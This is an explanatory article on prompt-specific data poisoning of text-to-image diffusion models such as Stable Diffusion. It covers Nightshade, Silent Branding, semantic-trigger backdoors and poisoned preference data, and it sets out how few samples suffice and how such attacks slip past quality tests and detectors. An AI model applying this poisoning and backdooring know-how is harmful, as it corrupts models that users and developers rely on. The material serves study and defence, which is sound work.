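# Prompt-specific poisoning attacks on diffusion models and how they differ from broad data poisoning

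## What is a prompt-specific poisoning attack?

A prompt-specific poisoning attack corrupts a text-to-image model through its training data, so that the model generates the wrong thing for one chosen word but still works for most others. Suppose the word is "dog". An attacker puts altered pictures on the web, and a company scrapes them along with millions of others, trains a model on them all and releases it. A user who then types "a dog running in snow" gets a picture of a cat running in snow, although a prompt for a castle still produces a castle.

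This kind of tampering is called data poisoning. The attacker changes the material a model learns from and leaves the training process alone. In the example, "dog" is the targeted concept, whose images the attacker wants to corrupt, and "cat" is the destination concept, which the poisoned model draws instead. A concept here is a word or phrase that names an object or a style. The user who gets the cat typed an ordinary prompt, and the attacker never had access to the company's code or computers.

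Getting pictures into a training set can be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) tested an attack using images from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The web domains hosting the images used in the attack were for sale for a total of $1,000. Poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, made a version of CLIP misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. It does not generate pictures, so the result supports only the first step of the dog-and-cat story.

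### How a word gets tied to a picture

Most of the research concerns latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computing power. An image encoder compresses each training picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder can turn a latent back into a picture. The encoder and decoder need training only once, and many models can then reuse them. A separate text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word.

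Between the two encoders sits the part that does the drawing, a denoising network. During training, the software mixes random noise into a picture's latent, and the network has to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average squared error small:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the latent after t steps of added noise, τ(y) is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the noise predicted by the network with weights θ. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and passes the final latent to the decoder.

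The caption enters through layers called cross-attention. Each location in the noisy latent yields a query vector, and each word yields a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares every query with every key, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one for each location, and gives that location the weighted average of the values:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of the key vectors. Learned matrices produce all three, so training determines which regions of the image the word "dog" affects and what it contributes there.

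In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) plotted these weights for each word of a prompt in Imagen, Google's image generator. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the weights for the word "bear" lined up with the bear's pixels. They also reused the weights from one picture to generate another after swapping a word in the prompt. When they changed a lemon cake to another kind of cake, the arrangement stayed the same, whereas reusing only the random seed gave an unrelated composition.

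If training includes a cat's latent paired with a caption about a dog, the error on that pair falls when the network, given the encoded word "dog", removes noise in a way that leaves a cat. One such pair changes the network very little, but with enough of them relative to ordinary dog pictures, the network learns to produce a cat whenever "dog" appears in the prompt.

The fault lies in the denoising weights that connect the text encoder to the image encoder, and neither encoder has to change. The text encoder still gives "dog" the same vectors, and the image encoder still compresses a photo of a dog in the same way. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, note that model trainers in practice keep both encoders fixed, whether they train from scratch or update an existing model. This is later practice and not a requirement of the design,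 since Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network. The Stable Diffusion 1.x models all share one image encoder, so anyone with a copy can compute in advance the latent that a picture will produce.

Ding and colleagues looked for the damage in the cross-attention layers. They updated three copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on 20,000 image-caption pairs. One set was clean, one included 200 pairs tying "fish" to bicycles, and one included 200 pairs tying "bird" to chandeliers. They then gave all three models the prompt "a photo of bird" with the same random seed and plotted the attention weights for the word "bird". The weights formed the outline of a bird in the clean model and the fish-to-bicycle model, but a chandelier in the bird-to-chandelier model. Three pictures from one seed don't measure how often this happens, but they show the failure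 where the mechanism predicts it, and in this test the attack on "fish" didn't disrupt "bird".

The effect also doesn't seem to depend on the kind of network. The Stable Diffusion models up to SDXL use a U-Net, an older image-processing architecture, while the more recent FLUX uses a transformer. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, trained both kinds on unaltered images with wrong captions. By their automatic count, 85% of the images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to show the targeted concept, as did 93% of SDXL's and 100% of FLUX's.

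### Captions, and two kinds of poison

Captions for early models came from the web page where each image appeared, usually from the alt-text, a short description that the page's author attaches to the image. Alt-text is often poor. In 2023, OpenAI reported in its DALL-E 3 documentation that the model improved significantly when a captioning model wrote the captions instead. A captioning model is a vision-language model, which takes in an image and produces text about it.

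Wu and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 13 popular image generators and found no concrete information on training data or captions for three of them (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX). Nine of the other ten used images from the internet, according to their documentation. Every documented model from DALL-E 3 onward used a captioning model. OpenAI and Google used their own, and the other developers used ones that anyone can download.

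Replacing alt-text with generated captions matters because the simplest poison depends on a false caption. This poison, called a dirty-label sample, is a training pair whose caption visibly does not match its image, such as an ordinary photo of a cat captioned "a dog on a sofa". If the trainer keeps the alt-text, the attacker controls both the image and the caption. If a captioning model rewrites the text, it will most likely write "a cat on a sofa", which matches the image, so the sample no longer works as poison.

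A clean-label sample looks correct to a person, such as a photo of a dog with a caption about a dog. The attacker has made small changes to the pixels, called a perturbation, so that the image encoder compresses the photo into a latent resembling a cat's. The denoising network works only on latents, so the clean-label dog photo and a dirty-label cat photo give it similar training data, a cat-like latent paired with "dog". Nightshade, the central attack in this literature, works this way, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains it with the same dog and cat example. Wu and colleagues instead altered images so that the captioning model writes the false caption.

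### Three training situations

How much poison an attack needs depends on the state of the model beforehand. "We poisoned Stable Diffusion" can describe very different experiments.

Training from scratch means starting with random weights, so everything the model associates with "dog" comes from the one dataset, including the poison. It also takes a lot of computing time. Wu and colleagues did it only once, because training Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smallest of their models, took about ten days on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their dataset held about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisoned pairs for each of 25 targeted concepts. The finished model failed on those concepts 97% of the time. Ding and colleagues put the training data of the released Stable Diffusion models at more than 170 million pairs each, so this test was far smaller than the training of those models.

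Continued training means updating a pretrained base model on newly collected data. Developers do this routinely. For example, successive Stable Diffusion versions built on earlier ones. The base model already correctly associates the word "dog" with images of dogs, and the poison must overwrite that association. But the new dataset is usually far smaller than the original, so the same number of poisoned pairs makes up a larger share of it.

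In their main continued-training tests, Wu and colleagues used 12,500 pairs, including 125 poisoned pairs for each of 25 concepts. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of the data for each concept and a quarter of the data in total. Ding and colleagues attacked a single concept, also with a 1% share, using 200 chandeliers among 20,000 pairs. An attacker who scatters images across the web can't count on reaching either share in a collection of hundreds of millions, and a high success rate in these experiments doesn't by itself establish that the same number of images would work at that scale.

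Fine-tuning means adapting a copy of a model to a narrow subject or style, often with 10 to 20 images. A hobbyist might fine-tune a model to generate pictures of one pet or to imitate one illustrator. Poison at this stage damages only that copy, while poison in the base model reaches all its users and can pass into later versions.

Ding and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both call their continued-training runs "fine-tuning", although they updated general-purpose models on thousands of varied pairs. The size and variety of the training set are better evidence of the kind of training than the label is.

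### How researchers score an attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of generated images judged, often by CLIP, not to show the targeted concept. Wu and colleagues prompted each poisoned model for a targeted concept, used CLIP to classify each image as one of 100 common concepts, and counted the attack as successful if the assigned concept was not the targeted one. They generated ten images per concept and averaged over 25 concepts, so each figure is based on about 250 images.

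A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores about 9% on this test, because the generator or the classifier sometimes gets an ordinary picture wrong. A 95% success rate should be compared with that baseline. The rate also doesn't measure whether the images show the destination concept. If the prompt is "dog", a picture of a cat, a toaster or a grey smear counts equally as a success. Wu and colleagues observed separately that their poisoned images often matched the destination concept.

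Human raters can also judge whether each generated image matches its prompt, and the researchers compute the rate as before. This is slower than using CLIP, but it provides a check on CLIP's results. The check is useful because some Stable Diffusion models use CLIP's own text encoder, so CLIP is not fully independent of the models it is used to evaluate.

The CLIP alignment score measures how closely an image matches its prompt, without sorting the image into a category. No score has been established as the cutoff for a match, so Ding and colleagues chose 0.236, which 90% of images from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 model exceeded. They then inspected image-prompt pairs by hand to check whether this cutoff was reasonable. The clean model's average score was 0.273, with a standard deviation of about 0.028, so a typical image scores only slightly higher than a failing one.

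The score can also miss obvious damage. When Ding and colleagues poisoned 100 concepts at once in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of images above their alignment threshold fell only from 91% to 85%, but the share that passed a separate test of visual appeal fell from 95% to 29%. Many of the images were a single block of colour. The researchers therefore also reported the share of images that passed both tests.

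Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. An image-recognition network extracts features from both batches, and FID measures the distance between the two groups of features, with lower scores being better. Ding and colleagues avoided FID, citing several studies that found it a poor guide to visual quality. FID also ignores the prompts, which is a weakness for measuring prompt-specific poisoning, because a model that generates realistic cats when prompted for dogs may still get a good score.

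## How does it differ from broad poisoning, backdoors and image-protection tools?

Researchers studied data poisoning in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, long before anyone tried to poison an image generator. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) divides those attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack, or broad poisoning, lowers a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen example, such as the picture that CLIP misclassified in the LAION-400M experiment.

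Prompt-specific poisoning doesn't fit well into any of these groups. Corrupting "dog" affects every prompt with that word, which is much more than one example but a tiny part of what people ask for. The user doesn't have to type anything unusual. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this kind of attack with backdoors and with Glaze and Mist, two tools that alter artworks to stop people from imitating an artist's style.

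| | Broad poisoning | Backdoor | Prompt-specific poisoning | Glaze and Mist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lower the model's overall quality | Produce the attacker's chosen output on a hidden signal | Corrupt one concept | Prevent imitation of a style |
| Inputs affected | All or most | Those with the trigger | Prompts with the targeted concept, and often related ones | Prompts to one fine-tuned copy |
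| Trigger | No | Yes | No | No |
| Access required | Training data, and usually knowledge of the model and training procedure | Training data and the user's input; for early diffusion backdoors, the training process as well | A few image-text pairs in the training data, plus any open model | The artist's images, before anyone trains on them |
| Share of data required | About 20% for classifiers | Above 5% for classifiers; half the dataset for one early diffusion backdoor | 0.1% to 0.2% of the new data in tests of Nightshade | Most or all of 10 to 20 images |
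| Would an ordinary quality test notice? | Yes | Usually not | Only if it covers the targeted concept | Yes, if it covers the imitated style |

### Why web-scale models seemed safe

In broad poisoning, the attacker adds a poisoned set D_p to the clean training set D_tr and hopes that the finished model does badly on new data. Lu and colleagues write this as one problem nested inside another:

max over D_p of L(D_v, w*), where w* is the w that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

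L is the loss, w is the model's parameters, and D_v is separate validation data. The trainer solves the inner problem by fitting the model to all the collected data. The attacker solves the outer problem and must work out how each change in the poison would alter the retrained model, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. Existing attacks that used only the training data often failed on deep networks, so Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker who also knows the model and the training procedure.

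Even with this knowledge, the damage was small. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports that the 2022 attack, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, reduced the accuracy of a small network for reading handwritten digits from 99.13% to 98.02%. At the same proportion, ResNet-18, a larger network, lost 5.54 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Some other attacks did noticeable damage only when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones.

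Perhaps the attacks were just not very good. But the 2023 paper also gives a reason to expect a limit. Training settles roughly where the pushes from all the data cancel out. Write g(μ; w) for the average gradient of the clean data, meaning the direction and strength in which those data would still change the parameters w, and g(ν; w) for the same quantity in the poison. If poison makes up a share λ of the mixture, the attacker can reach the parameters w only if

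(1 − λ) g(μ; w) + λ g(ν; w) = 0

In least-squares regression, one extreme data point can have an arbitrarily large gradient (the signal that adjusts a model's parameters during training), so any share of poisoned data can be enough. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, this effect is limited. Measured along the target model's parameters, w, no data point's gradient can oppose that of the clean data with a strength of more than about 0.28. If the clean data's gradient has a strength of 0.028, the attacker needs poisoned data equal to about 10% of the clean data. With less, no choice of poisoned points can produce the target model. Lu and colleagues find similar thresholds for most classifiers, but each applies to one set of parameters, and some other bad model might be easier to produce.

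Their experiments also show that an attacker can do more damage by editing a model's weights directly than by poisoning its training data. A direct edit cut the digit-reading network's accuracy to about 73%, even though it changed the weights less than the poisoning attack had.

In theory, an attack's success depends on the ratio of poison to clean data, so a hundred times more clean data requires a hundred times more poison. Shan and colleagues cite earlier work on neural-network classifiers, which found that backdoors require poisoning more than 5% of the training data and indiscriminate attacks more than 20%. LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set for image generators, has 600 million image-text pairs, so 5% would be 30 million images and 20% would be 120 million. Even 1% would be six million. According to Shan and colleagues, the common view was therefore that nobody without special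 resources could poison a large diffusion model.

This reasoning has a gap, because the 20% figure is for lowering accuracy on everything. An attacker who only wants to change "dog" has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs and closely related concepts, and any one concept takes up a very small part of a large dataset. The classifier thresholds don't carry over in any simple way either, because a diffusion model learns by reducing a squared error, as least-squares regression does, and least-squares regression has no threshold. But that result covers a linear model and data points of unlimited size, whereas pixels have a fixed range, so it doesn't prove that diffusion models are vulnerable, which has to be tested by experiment.

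Broad poisoning is also easy to detect, because it aims to lower overall quality, which any standard test measures. Poisoning one concept hardly changes the average. On the CLIP alignment score, Shan and colleagues measured 0.33 for a clean SDXL and 0.20 for a model that outputs random noise. If the targeted concept appeared in 1% of the test prompts and the poisoned model drew pure noise for all of them, the average would fall by only 0.0013. A well-drawn cat in place of a dog would probably lower it by less. The 0.0013 is a calculated figure, because the smallest number of concepts Shan and colleagues poisoned when testing SDXL's overall quality was 100. A trainer who tested each common concept separately would have a much better chance of noticing the attack.

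### Early backdoors in diffusion models

Like prompt-specific poisoning, a backdoor leaves most outputs unchanged, but the attacker must both link a trigger to a chosen output during training and get that trigger into the input when someone uses the model, for instance by typing it. Ordinary users won't set off a well-chosen trigger by accident, which keeps the backdoor hidden.

The first backdoors for diffusion models required a lot of access. As Shan and colleagues describe them, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, both from 2023, assume an attacker who can modify the denoising steps. An attack by Zhai and colleagues, also from 2023, assumes control over the training loss and requires poisoning half of the dataset. Someone who only posts pictures on the web has no such control, so the attacker would have to be the person training the model or an intruder with access to that person's code.

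Such attacks are still a realistic danger for people who download models from strangers, because ordinary tests are a poor way to tell whether a model has a backdoor. Chen, Jiang and colleagues compared six earlier backdoors on prompts without the trigger in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). The clean model had an FID of 24.49, and five of the six backdoored models scored between 24.21 and 24.81. The exception, an attack that alters the text encoder, scored 48.70. The attack by Zhai and colleagues left FID at 24.43, but it succeeded only 53.6% of the time when the trigger was present.

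### What a prompt-specific attacker can do

Shan and colleagues assume an attacker much closer to an ordinary internet user. This attacker can add a small number of image-text pairs to the training data and can choose both the image and the text. The attacker can also run a copy of an open text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, but has no access to the rest of the pipeline, including training and deployment.

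The attacker needs an open model because calculating the perturbations requires an image encoder. In the first Nightshade experiments on existing models, the attacker had the clean version of the model under attack, which is a generous assumption when the victim keeps its model private. When Shan and colleagues later gave the attacker a different model from the trainer's, the success rate usually fell but stayed above 70%.

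If the trainer rewrites the captions, the attacker can no longer freely choose the text. Nightshade makes little use of that freedom anyway, because its samples are clean-label.

"A small number" refers to the poisoned pairs that reach the training run. The attacker may have to post many more, because they don't know which sites the trainer will scrape or when. If one in a hundred posted images gets through, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned pairs has to post 10,000. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that trainers will probably fail to collect a large portion of the poison, and give this as a reason to make each sample as strong as possible.

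With these assumptions, 100 poisoned pairs were enough for an 85% success rate on SDXL in continued training. The paper lists 100,000 clean pairs for that test in its main text but 50,000 in its appendix, so the poison amounted to 0.1% or 0.2%. Both shares are far below the figures for classifiers, though they are measured against only the new data in one update.

A prompt-specific attacker knows less in some ways than the attacker in Lu and colleagues' work on broad poisoning, who sees the clean training data and knows the training procedure. The prompt-specific attacker never sees the rest of the training data and doesn't need to, because the aim is much narrower.

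### Glaze and Mist

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way for copyright holders to discourage scraping, so it is easy to confuse with Glaze and Mist. All three tools perturb images in ways that interfere with what a model learns from them, and three of Nightshade's six developers had also worked on Glaze.

Glaze and Mist are meant to disrupt fine-tuning. If an illustrator has treated most or all of the pictures that someone uses to fine-tune a local copy of a model, the copy fails to learn the illustrator's style. Nightshade is meant to corrupt the base model, where a few treated images must work despite being mixed with everyone else's untreated ones.

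Disrupting a model is easier when nearly all of its training data has been perturbed. Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction for classifiers. They exclude work on "unlearnable examples", in which a dataset's owner perturbs all of it before release so that models learn little from it. Adding poison to a clean dataset can never change 100% of it, and they note that this seemingly small difference has a large effect on how an attack works and how well. In the equation above, perturbing the whole dataset means λ = 1, which leaves no clean data to counteract the perturbations. Lu and colleagues also relay the criticism that such protection gives data owners a false sense of security.

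Shan and colleagues tested whether Glaze could be adapted to attack a concept in a base model, as Nightshade does. It took 800 poisoned samples to succeed, about as many as an attack using plain mislabelled pictures, where 750 samples gave an 85% success rate. So the perturbation alone doesn't explain why Nightshade needs so few images. The tools aren't interchangeable for artists either. A handful of images treated with Glaze will have little effect on a base model, and Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to damage a shared model, not to keep one artist's style out of a fine-tuned copy.

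### Silent Branding

Three more recent attacks are hard to place in the table's categories. One puts a company's logo into a model's pictures without a trigger word. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) based *Silent Branding Attack* on the observation that image generators pick up whatever keeps recurring in their training pictures. They fine-tuned SDXL on images of the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then put the toy into its pictures even for prompts like "a cozy campfire scene".

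The attacker uses software to blend a logo into existing images, for example on a backpack or a wall, and leaves the captions unchanged. The attacker then uploads the altered collection to a site where people share datasets. Someone who downloads it to fine-tune a model gets a model that puts the logo in the images it generates. Because the attacker publishes the dataset, they can poison a much larger share of it than would be realistic in a web scrape.

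Jang and colleagues averaged their results over eight invented logos. When 25% of the training images in a set from the image generator Midjourney contained a logo, 10.5% of the generated images did too. This rose to 25.6% when half the training images had a logo, and to 45% when all of them did. A set of tarot cards gave similar results, from 14.25% up to about 40%. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and a second model trained on images from a poisoned one also produced logos.

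This attack has no trigger and no targeted concept. Like broad poisoning, it can affect all kinds of prompts, since the logo can turn up in a picture of anything. Broad poisoning usually lowers quality too, but this attack does not. The CLIP alignment score after fine-tuning was 0.313, against 0.314 for the clean dataset, so a standard quality test would miss the attack.

Jang and colleagues also tried tying the logo to a word by adding it only to images of backpacks. With 5% of the data poisoned, the logo appeared in 48.5% of generated images. With 25% poisoned, it appeared in 78.5%, compared with 10.5% when the logo wasn't tied to a word. This fits the idea that a narrow target needs less poison.

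They call "backpack" a trigger and list Nightshade among the trigger-based attacks, while Shan and colleagues say that Nightshade needs no trigger. Both attacks depend on a word in the prompt, and the two groups agree about what happens in the model. They disagree only about whether a word that people type anyway should count as a trigger. The distinction is useful for assessing risk because ordinary users will often run into a corrupted "backpack" but almost never a nonsense string that only the attacker knows. The backpack attack is close to prompt-specific poisoning, except that the model still draws a backpack.

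### Backdoors with a meaning as the trigger

Older backdoors respond to a fixed word, character or sentence structure, which a defender can search for by trying many candidates. Chen and colleagues built a backdoor that responds to a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it.

They did this by directly editing the matrices that produce the keys and values in the model's cross-attention layers. After the edit, a description of the trigger scene gives nearly the same keys and values as a quite different sentence chosen by the attacker, so the model draws what that sentence describes. A second term in the objective penalises any change to the keys and values for fragments of the description, so that "a cat" or "in the garden" alone still works normally.

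The researchers used 11 wordings of the scene to make the edit and 100 new ones to test it. The backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. Incomplete descriptions set it off by mistake in an average of 3.04% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.72% on SDXL, compared with 78% and 81% without the second term. On SDXL, the rate rose to 37.8% for prompts that left out the subject of the scene and 30% for those that left out the setting. Unrelated prompts never activated the backdoor. FID on ordinary prompts was 23.83, slightly better than the clean model's score.

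Chen and colleagues also ran four existing detection methods, which caught 2% to 25.8% of the triggered prompts. Even these rates may overstate how well the methods work, because they flagged 5% to 19% of prompts on a clean model.

This is still a backdoor, because few users will happen to describe a scene with a particular subject, action, object and setting. It resembles prompt-specific poisoning, whose effects also depend partly on meaning, since poisoning "dog" tends to damage "puppy" as well. But here the attacker needs write access to the model's weights and poisons no training data. Lu and colleagues found this direct route much more powerful than poisoning. It threatens people who download a finished model from an unknown publisher, but not a company that trains its own model on scraped images.

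### Poisoned preferences

Attackers can poison human feedback as well as training images. Many recent image generators go through a further stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two pictures for the same prompt and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they liked. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents BadReward, an attack that poisons these comparisons. Its survey of 14 popular generators found that every one released since August 2025 with a public technical report had gone through this stage.

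Duan and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One can insert finished comparisons, including the verdict on which picture is better, but knows nothing about the internals of the victim's models. The other can only submit pairs of pictures and must leave the verdict to human annotators. To compensate, this second attacker needs to know which image encoder the training relies on and have a copy of it. Encoders like CLIP are public, so this is plausible, but it is a more specific requirement than Nightshade's. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume access to the annotation process and can't verify that assumption.

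Suppose an attacker wants pictures of fruit to show strawberries. The attacker submits a good picture of another fruit, with a perturbation that gives it the features of a strawberry picture, alongside a worse picture. Annotators choose the first picture because it is better, and training then associates strawberry features with a high score when the prompt mentions fruit. In a small blind study with 120 such pairs, annotators preferred the altered picture in 91.67% of cases and flagged 0.83% as suspicious. Some developers use an AI model to compare pictures, and Duan and colleagues didn't test whether it would also prefer the altered one.

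Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the preference data and tried six goals on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They used two training methods, one that learns directly from the comparisons and one that first trains a separate model to score pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the direct method, the share of fruit pictures with strawberries rose from 6.25% to 96.88%, the highest rate in the study. The clear failure was an attempt to make "cat" produce anime-style cartoon cats on the same model, which reached 15.62% with the direct method and 1.95% with the other. They think it failed because the clean model never drew such cats (0 of 256 test images), so training had almost nothing to reward.

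On general prompts, scores for alignment and visual appeal changed by less than 1%, so an ordinary quality test would miss this attack as well. Duan and colleagues call "fruit" and "cat" triggers and describe the attacker's goal as that of a backdoor, but these are everyday words, so the effect on users is much closer to that of prompt-specific poisoning. The attacker needs different access, though. Poisoning 2% of a preference dataset also isn't comparable to poisoning 2% of a web scrape, because preference datasets are far smaller.

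BadReward also shows a limit of the usual attack success rate, which counts images that fail to show the targeted concept. Another of the six goals was to make pictures of a CEO show a bald person. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the direct method raised the share of bald CEOs from 9.38% to 92.19%. Those pictures could all still show a CEO, in which case the usual measure would count none of them as successful attacks. Duan and colleagues instead asked three vision-language models whether the added feature was present and took the majority answer.

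## Why can a small number of samples change one concept?

Any one concept takes up a tiny part of a web-scale dataset, a property Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million image-text pairs, by treating every noun in the captions as a concept and counting the captions that contained it. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in under 0.04% of captions, or fewer than 240,000 images.

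Even words that are popular in prompts are rare in captions, so that figure doesn't only reflect the obscure nouns that make up most of a dictionary. Shan and colleagues took ten of the words people use most in Midjourney prompts, and on average each appeared in 0.07% of captions. The most frequent of the ten, "night", appeared in 0.22%. "Dog" appears in about 0.1%, or roughly 600,000 images.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) also found a long tail of rare concepts in LAION-400M. It estimated how often 4,029 concepts occur in the dataset and built a test set from the rarest, leaving out any with a count of zero.

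### Counting words and counting meanings

A picture captioned "a puppy on the sofa" doesn't contain the word "dog", but it still helps a model learn what dogs look like. Counting only the captions that contain "dog" therefore understates how much clean data there is to counteract the poison. Shan and colleagues also calculated a semantic frequency, which counts the images for a concept and for related concepts. They used CLIP's text encoder to turn each noun into a vector and treated two nouns as related if their vectors were less than 4.8 apart, a cutoff based on the distances between known synonyms.

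Semantic frequency can be much higher than word frequency. For "alien", which has few closely related words, it is 0.012%, compared with a word frequency of 0.0087%. For "dragon" it is about double, at 0.104% compared with 0.049%. For "portrait" it is 3.28% compared with 0.17%, presumably because captions use so many other words for pictures of people. Even so, over 92% of concepts have a semantic frequency below 0.2%, and the highest for any noun is 4.17%.

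Semantic frequency is also a better predictor than word frequency of which concepts are easy to poison. When Shan and colleagues attacked 15 objects of varying rarity, the success rate correlated strongly with semantic frequency but only weakly with word frequency. Fifteen is a small sample, but the result suggests that images of related concepts, such as puppies, help protect "dog" from poisoning.

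Neither measure is exact, because a different cutoff would give different semantic frequencies and a word can have several meanings. "Mouse", one of the objects in the attack tests, can mean an animal or a computer accessory. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a more careful count, which takes a list of synonyms from ChatGPT, searches the captions for them, and drops captions that use the word in another sense. Shan and colleagues describe no such check, so their frequencies are best read as rough estimates.

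### A test with mislabelled pictures

If sparsity makes a model vulnerable, even crude poison should work in fairly small amounts. Shan and colleagues tested this with dirty-label samples. Each sample paired a caption that mentioned the targeted concept with an image of an unrelated destination concept, and neither included the other's concept.

The attacks targeted 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) on four models. One was a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on a million captioned images from the public Conceptual Captions dataset. Each training run took eight days on an A100. The other three were pretrained models updated on new captioned images from LAION. These were Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, an open image generator with a different architecture.

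CLIP classified the generated images, and 185 people recruited online rated on a five-point scale how well images matched their prompts. Either of the two lowest scores counted as a successful attack. In the model trained from scratch, 500 mislabelled pairs gave a success rate of 77% according to CLIP and 82% according to the raters. With 1,000 pairs, the rates were 92% and 98%. For clean models, the CLIP rate was below 8%. The raters generally found more failures than CLIP did, so the CLIP rates are probably not too high.

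The pretrained models were harder to poison. In SDXL, 500 pairs had only a weak effect on the example pictures. It took 750 pairs to reach 85% on both measures, and 1,000 to pass 90%.

This difference is surprisingly small. The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept. The pretrained models had already learned from about 986,000 per concept, over 400 times as many, yet attacking them took less than twice as much poison. A likely reason is that the earlier images determined the starting weights but are no longer in the training data, so only the new data adjust the weights during the update. If the new data contain few correct pictures of dogs, little in them will pull the model back towards drawing dogs.

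### Why styles fell more easily

On all four models, the mislabelled pairs corrupted styles more easily than objects. Shan and colleagues think this is because a style usually fills the whole picture, while an object takes up only part of it. Their explanation fits the training loss, which averages the error over every location in the latent. The network can learn something about "cubism" from every part of a cubist painting, but in a photo captioned "dog", much of the error may come from the grass and the sky.

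The scoring may also have contributed. For styles, CLIP classified images into 30 options, which included cubism, analytical cubism and synthetic cubism. An image that changed from one of these to another would count as a successful attack, whereas an image of a dog has to change a lot before CLIP labels it a bicycle. Rarity could be another factor, since the styles "anime" and "fantasy" have semantic frequencies of only 0.036% and 0.047%.

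### What 100 samples are up against

Nightshade needs far fewer samples than the mislabelling attack because it chooses and alters each one to have more effect. Its main reported figure is about 100 samples. Whether that is a lot depends on how many clean images of the same concept are in the training run.

On the model they trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues measured how many Nightshade samples it took to reach a 90% success rate as they added more clean images related to the targeted concept. The number rose linearly with the amount of related clean data, and on average the attack needed poison equal to 2% of that data. For a concept with 2,260 related images, that is about 45 samples. The 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pairs in the earlier test equalled 22% to 44% of the related clean data.

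The figure of 45 is probably a little low. In the same paper, 50 Nightshade samples gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, short of the 90% expected under the 2% rule. The rule is an average, so individual concepts will need more or fewer samples.

With 2% poison, a model that simply reproduced the mix in its training data would draw a cat about once in every fifty prompts for a dog. The poison can have a larger effect because Nightshade's samples are all designed to push the model in one direction, while the clean data don't all push it the same way. Many of the related clean images have captions about puppies or wolves that never mention "dog", and the ones that do mention it vary widely in content and quality.

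The table applies the measured frequencies to the three example words. The columns after the second are calculated, and the last is an untested extrapolation.

| Concept | Semantic frequency | Related images in 600 million pairs | Related images in an update of 100,000 pairs | 2% of the related images in 600 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 12 | 1,440 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 104 | about 12,500 |
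| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 3,280 | about 394,000 |

In an update of 100,000 pairs, 100 poisoned samples for "dragon" would nearly match the 104 clean images related to it. In an update of 50,000 pairs, the size given in the paper's appendix, they would outnumber the roughly 52 clean images almost two to one. For "alien", 100 poisoned samples would outnumber the clean images at either size. These figures are approximate because the concept frequencies come from LAION-Aesthetic, while the updates came from the larger LAION-5B.

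The 100 poison samples used in continued training were a tiny share of the new data but a large share of the new data about one concept, which helps explain why they succeeded. "Portrait" would be a harder target because even a small update would contain thousands of related images.

If the 2% rule held for a model trained from scratch on all 600 million pairs, an attacker would need about 12,500 samples for "dragon" and 1,440 for "alien". The "dragon" figure is only 0.002% of the dataset and far below the millions that people once assumed, but it is 125 times the headline figure of 100. If one in a hundred posted images reached the training set, the attacker would have to post about 1.25 million images to poison "dragon".

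These numbers are doubtful because the rule comes from one fairly small model trained on about a million pairs. Extending it to 600 million assumes that the straight line continues far beyond the range tested. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, which would make the true numbers lower. Shan and colleagues didn't train a model from scratch at that scale, and doing so would be extremely expensive.

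### Does the count or the share matter?

For the image model trained from scratch, the attack's success depended on the amount of poison relative to the clean data about the same concept. Dataset size matters indirectly, since a larger scrape normally includes more clean images of a given concept, such as dogs.

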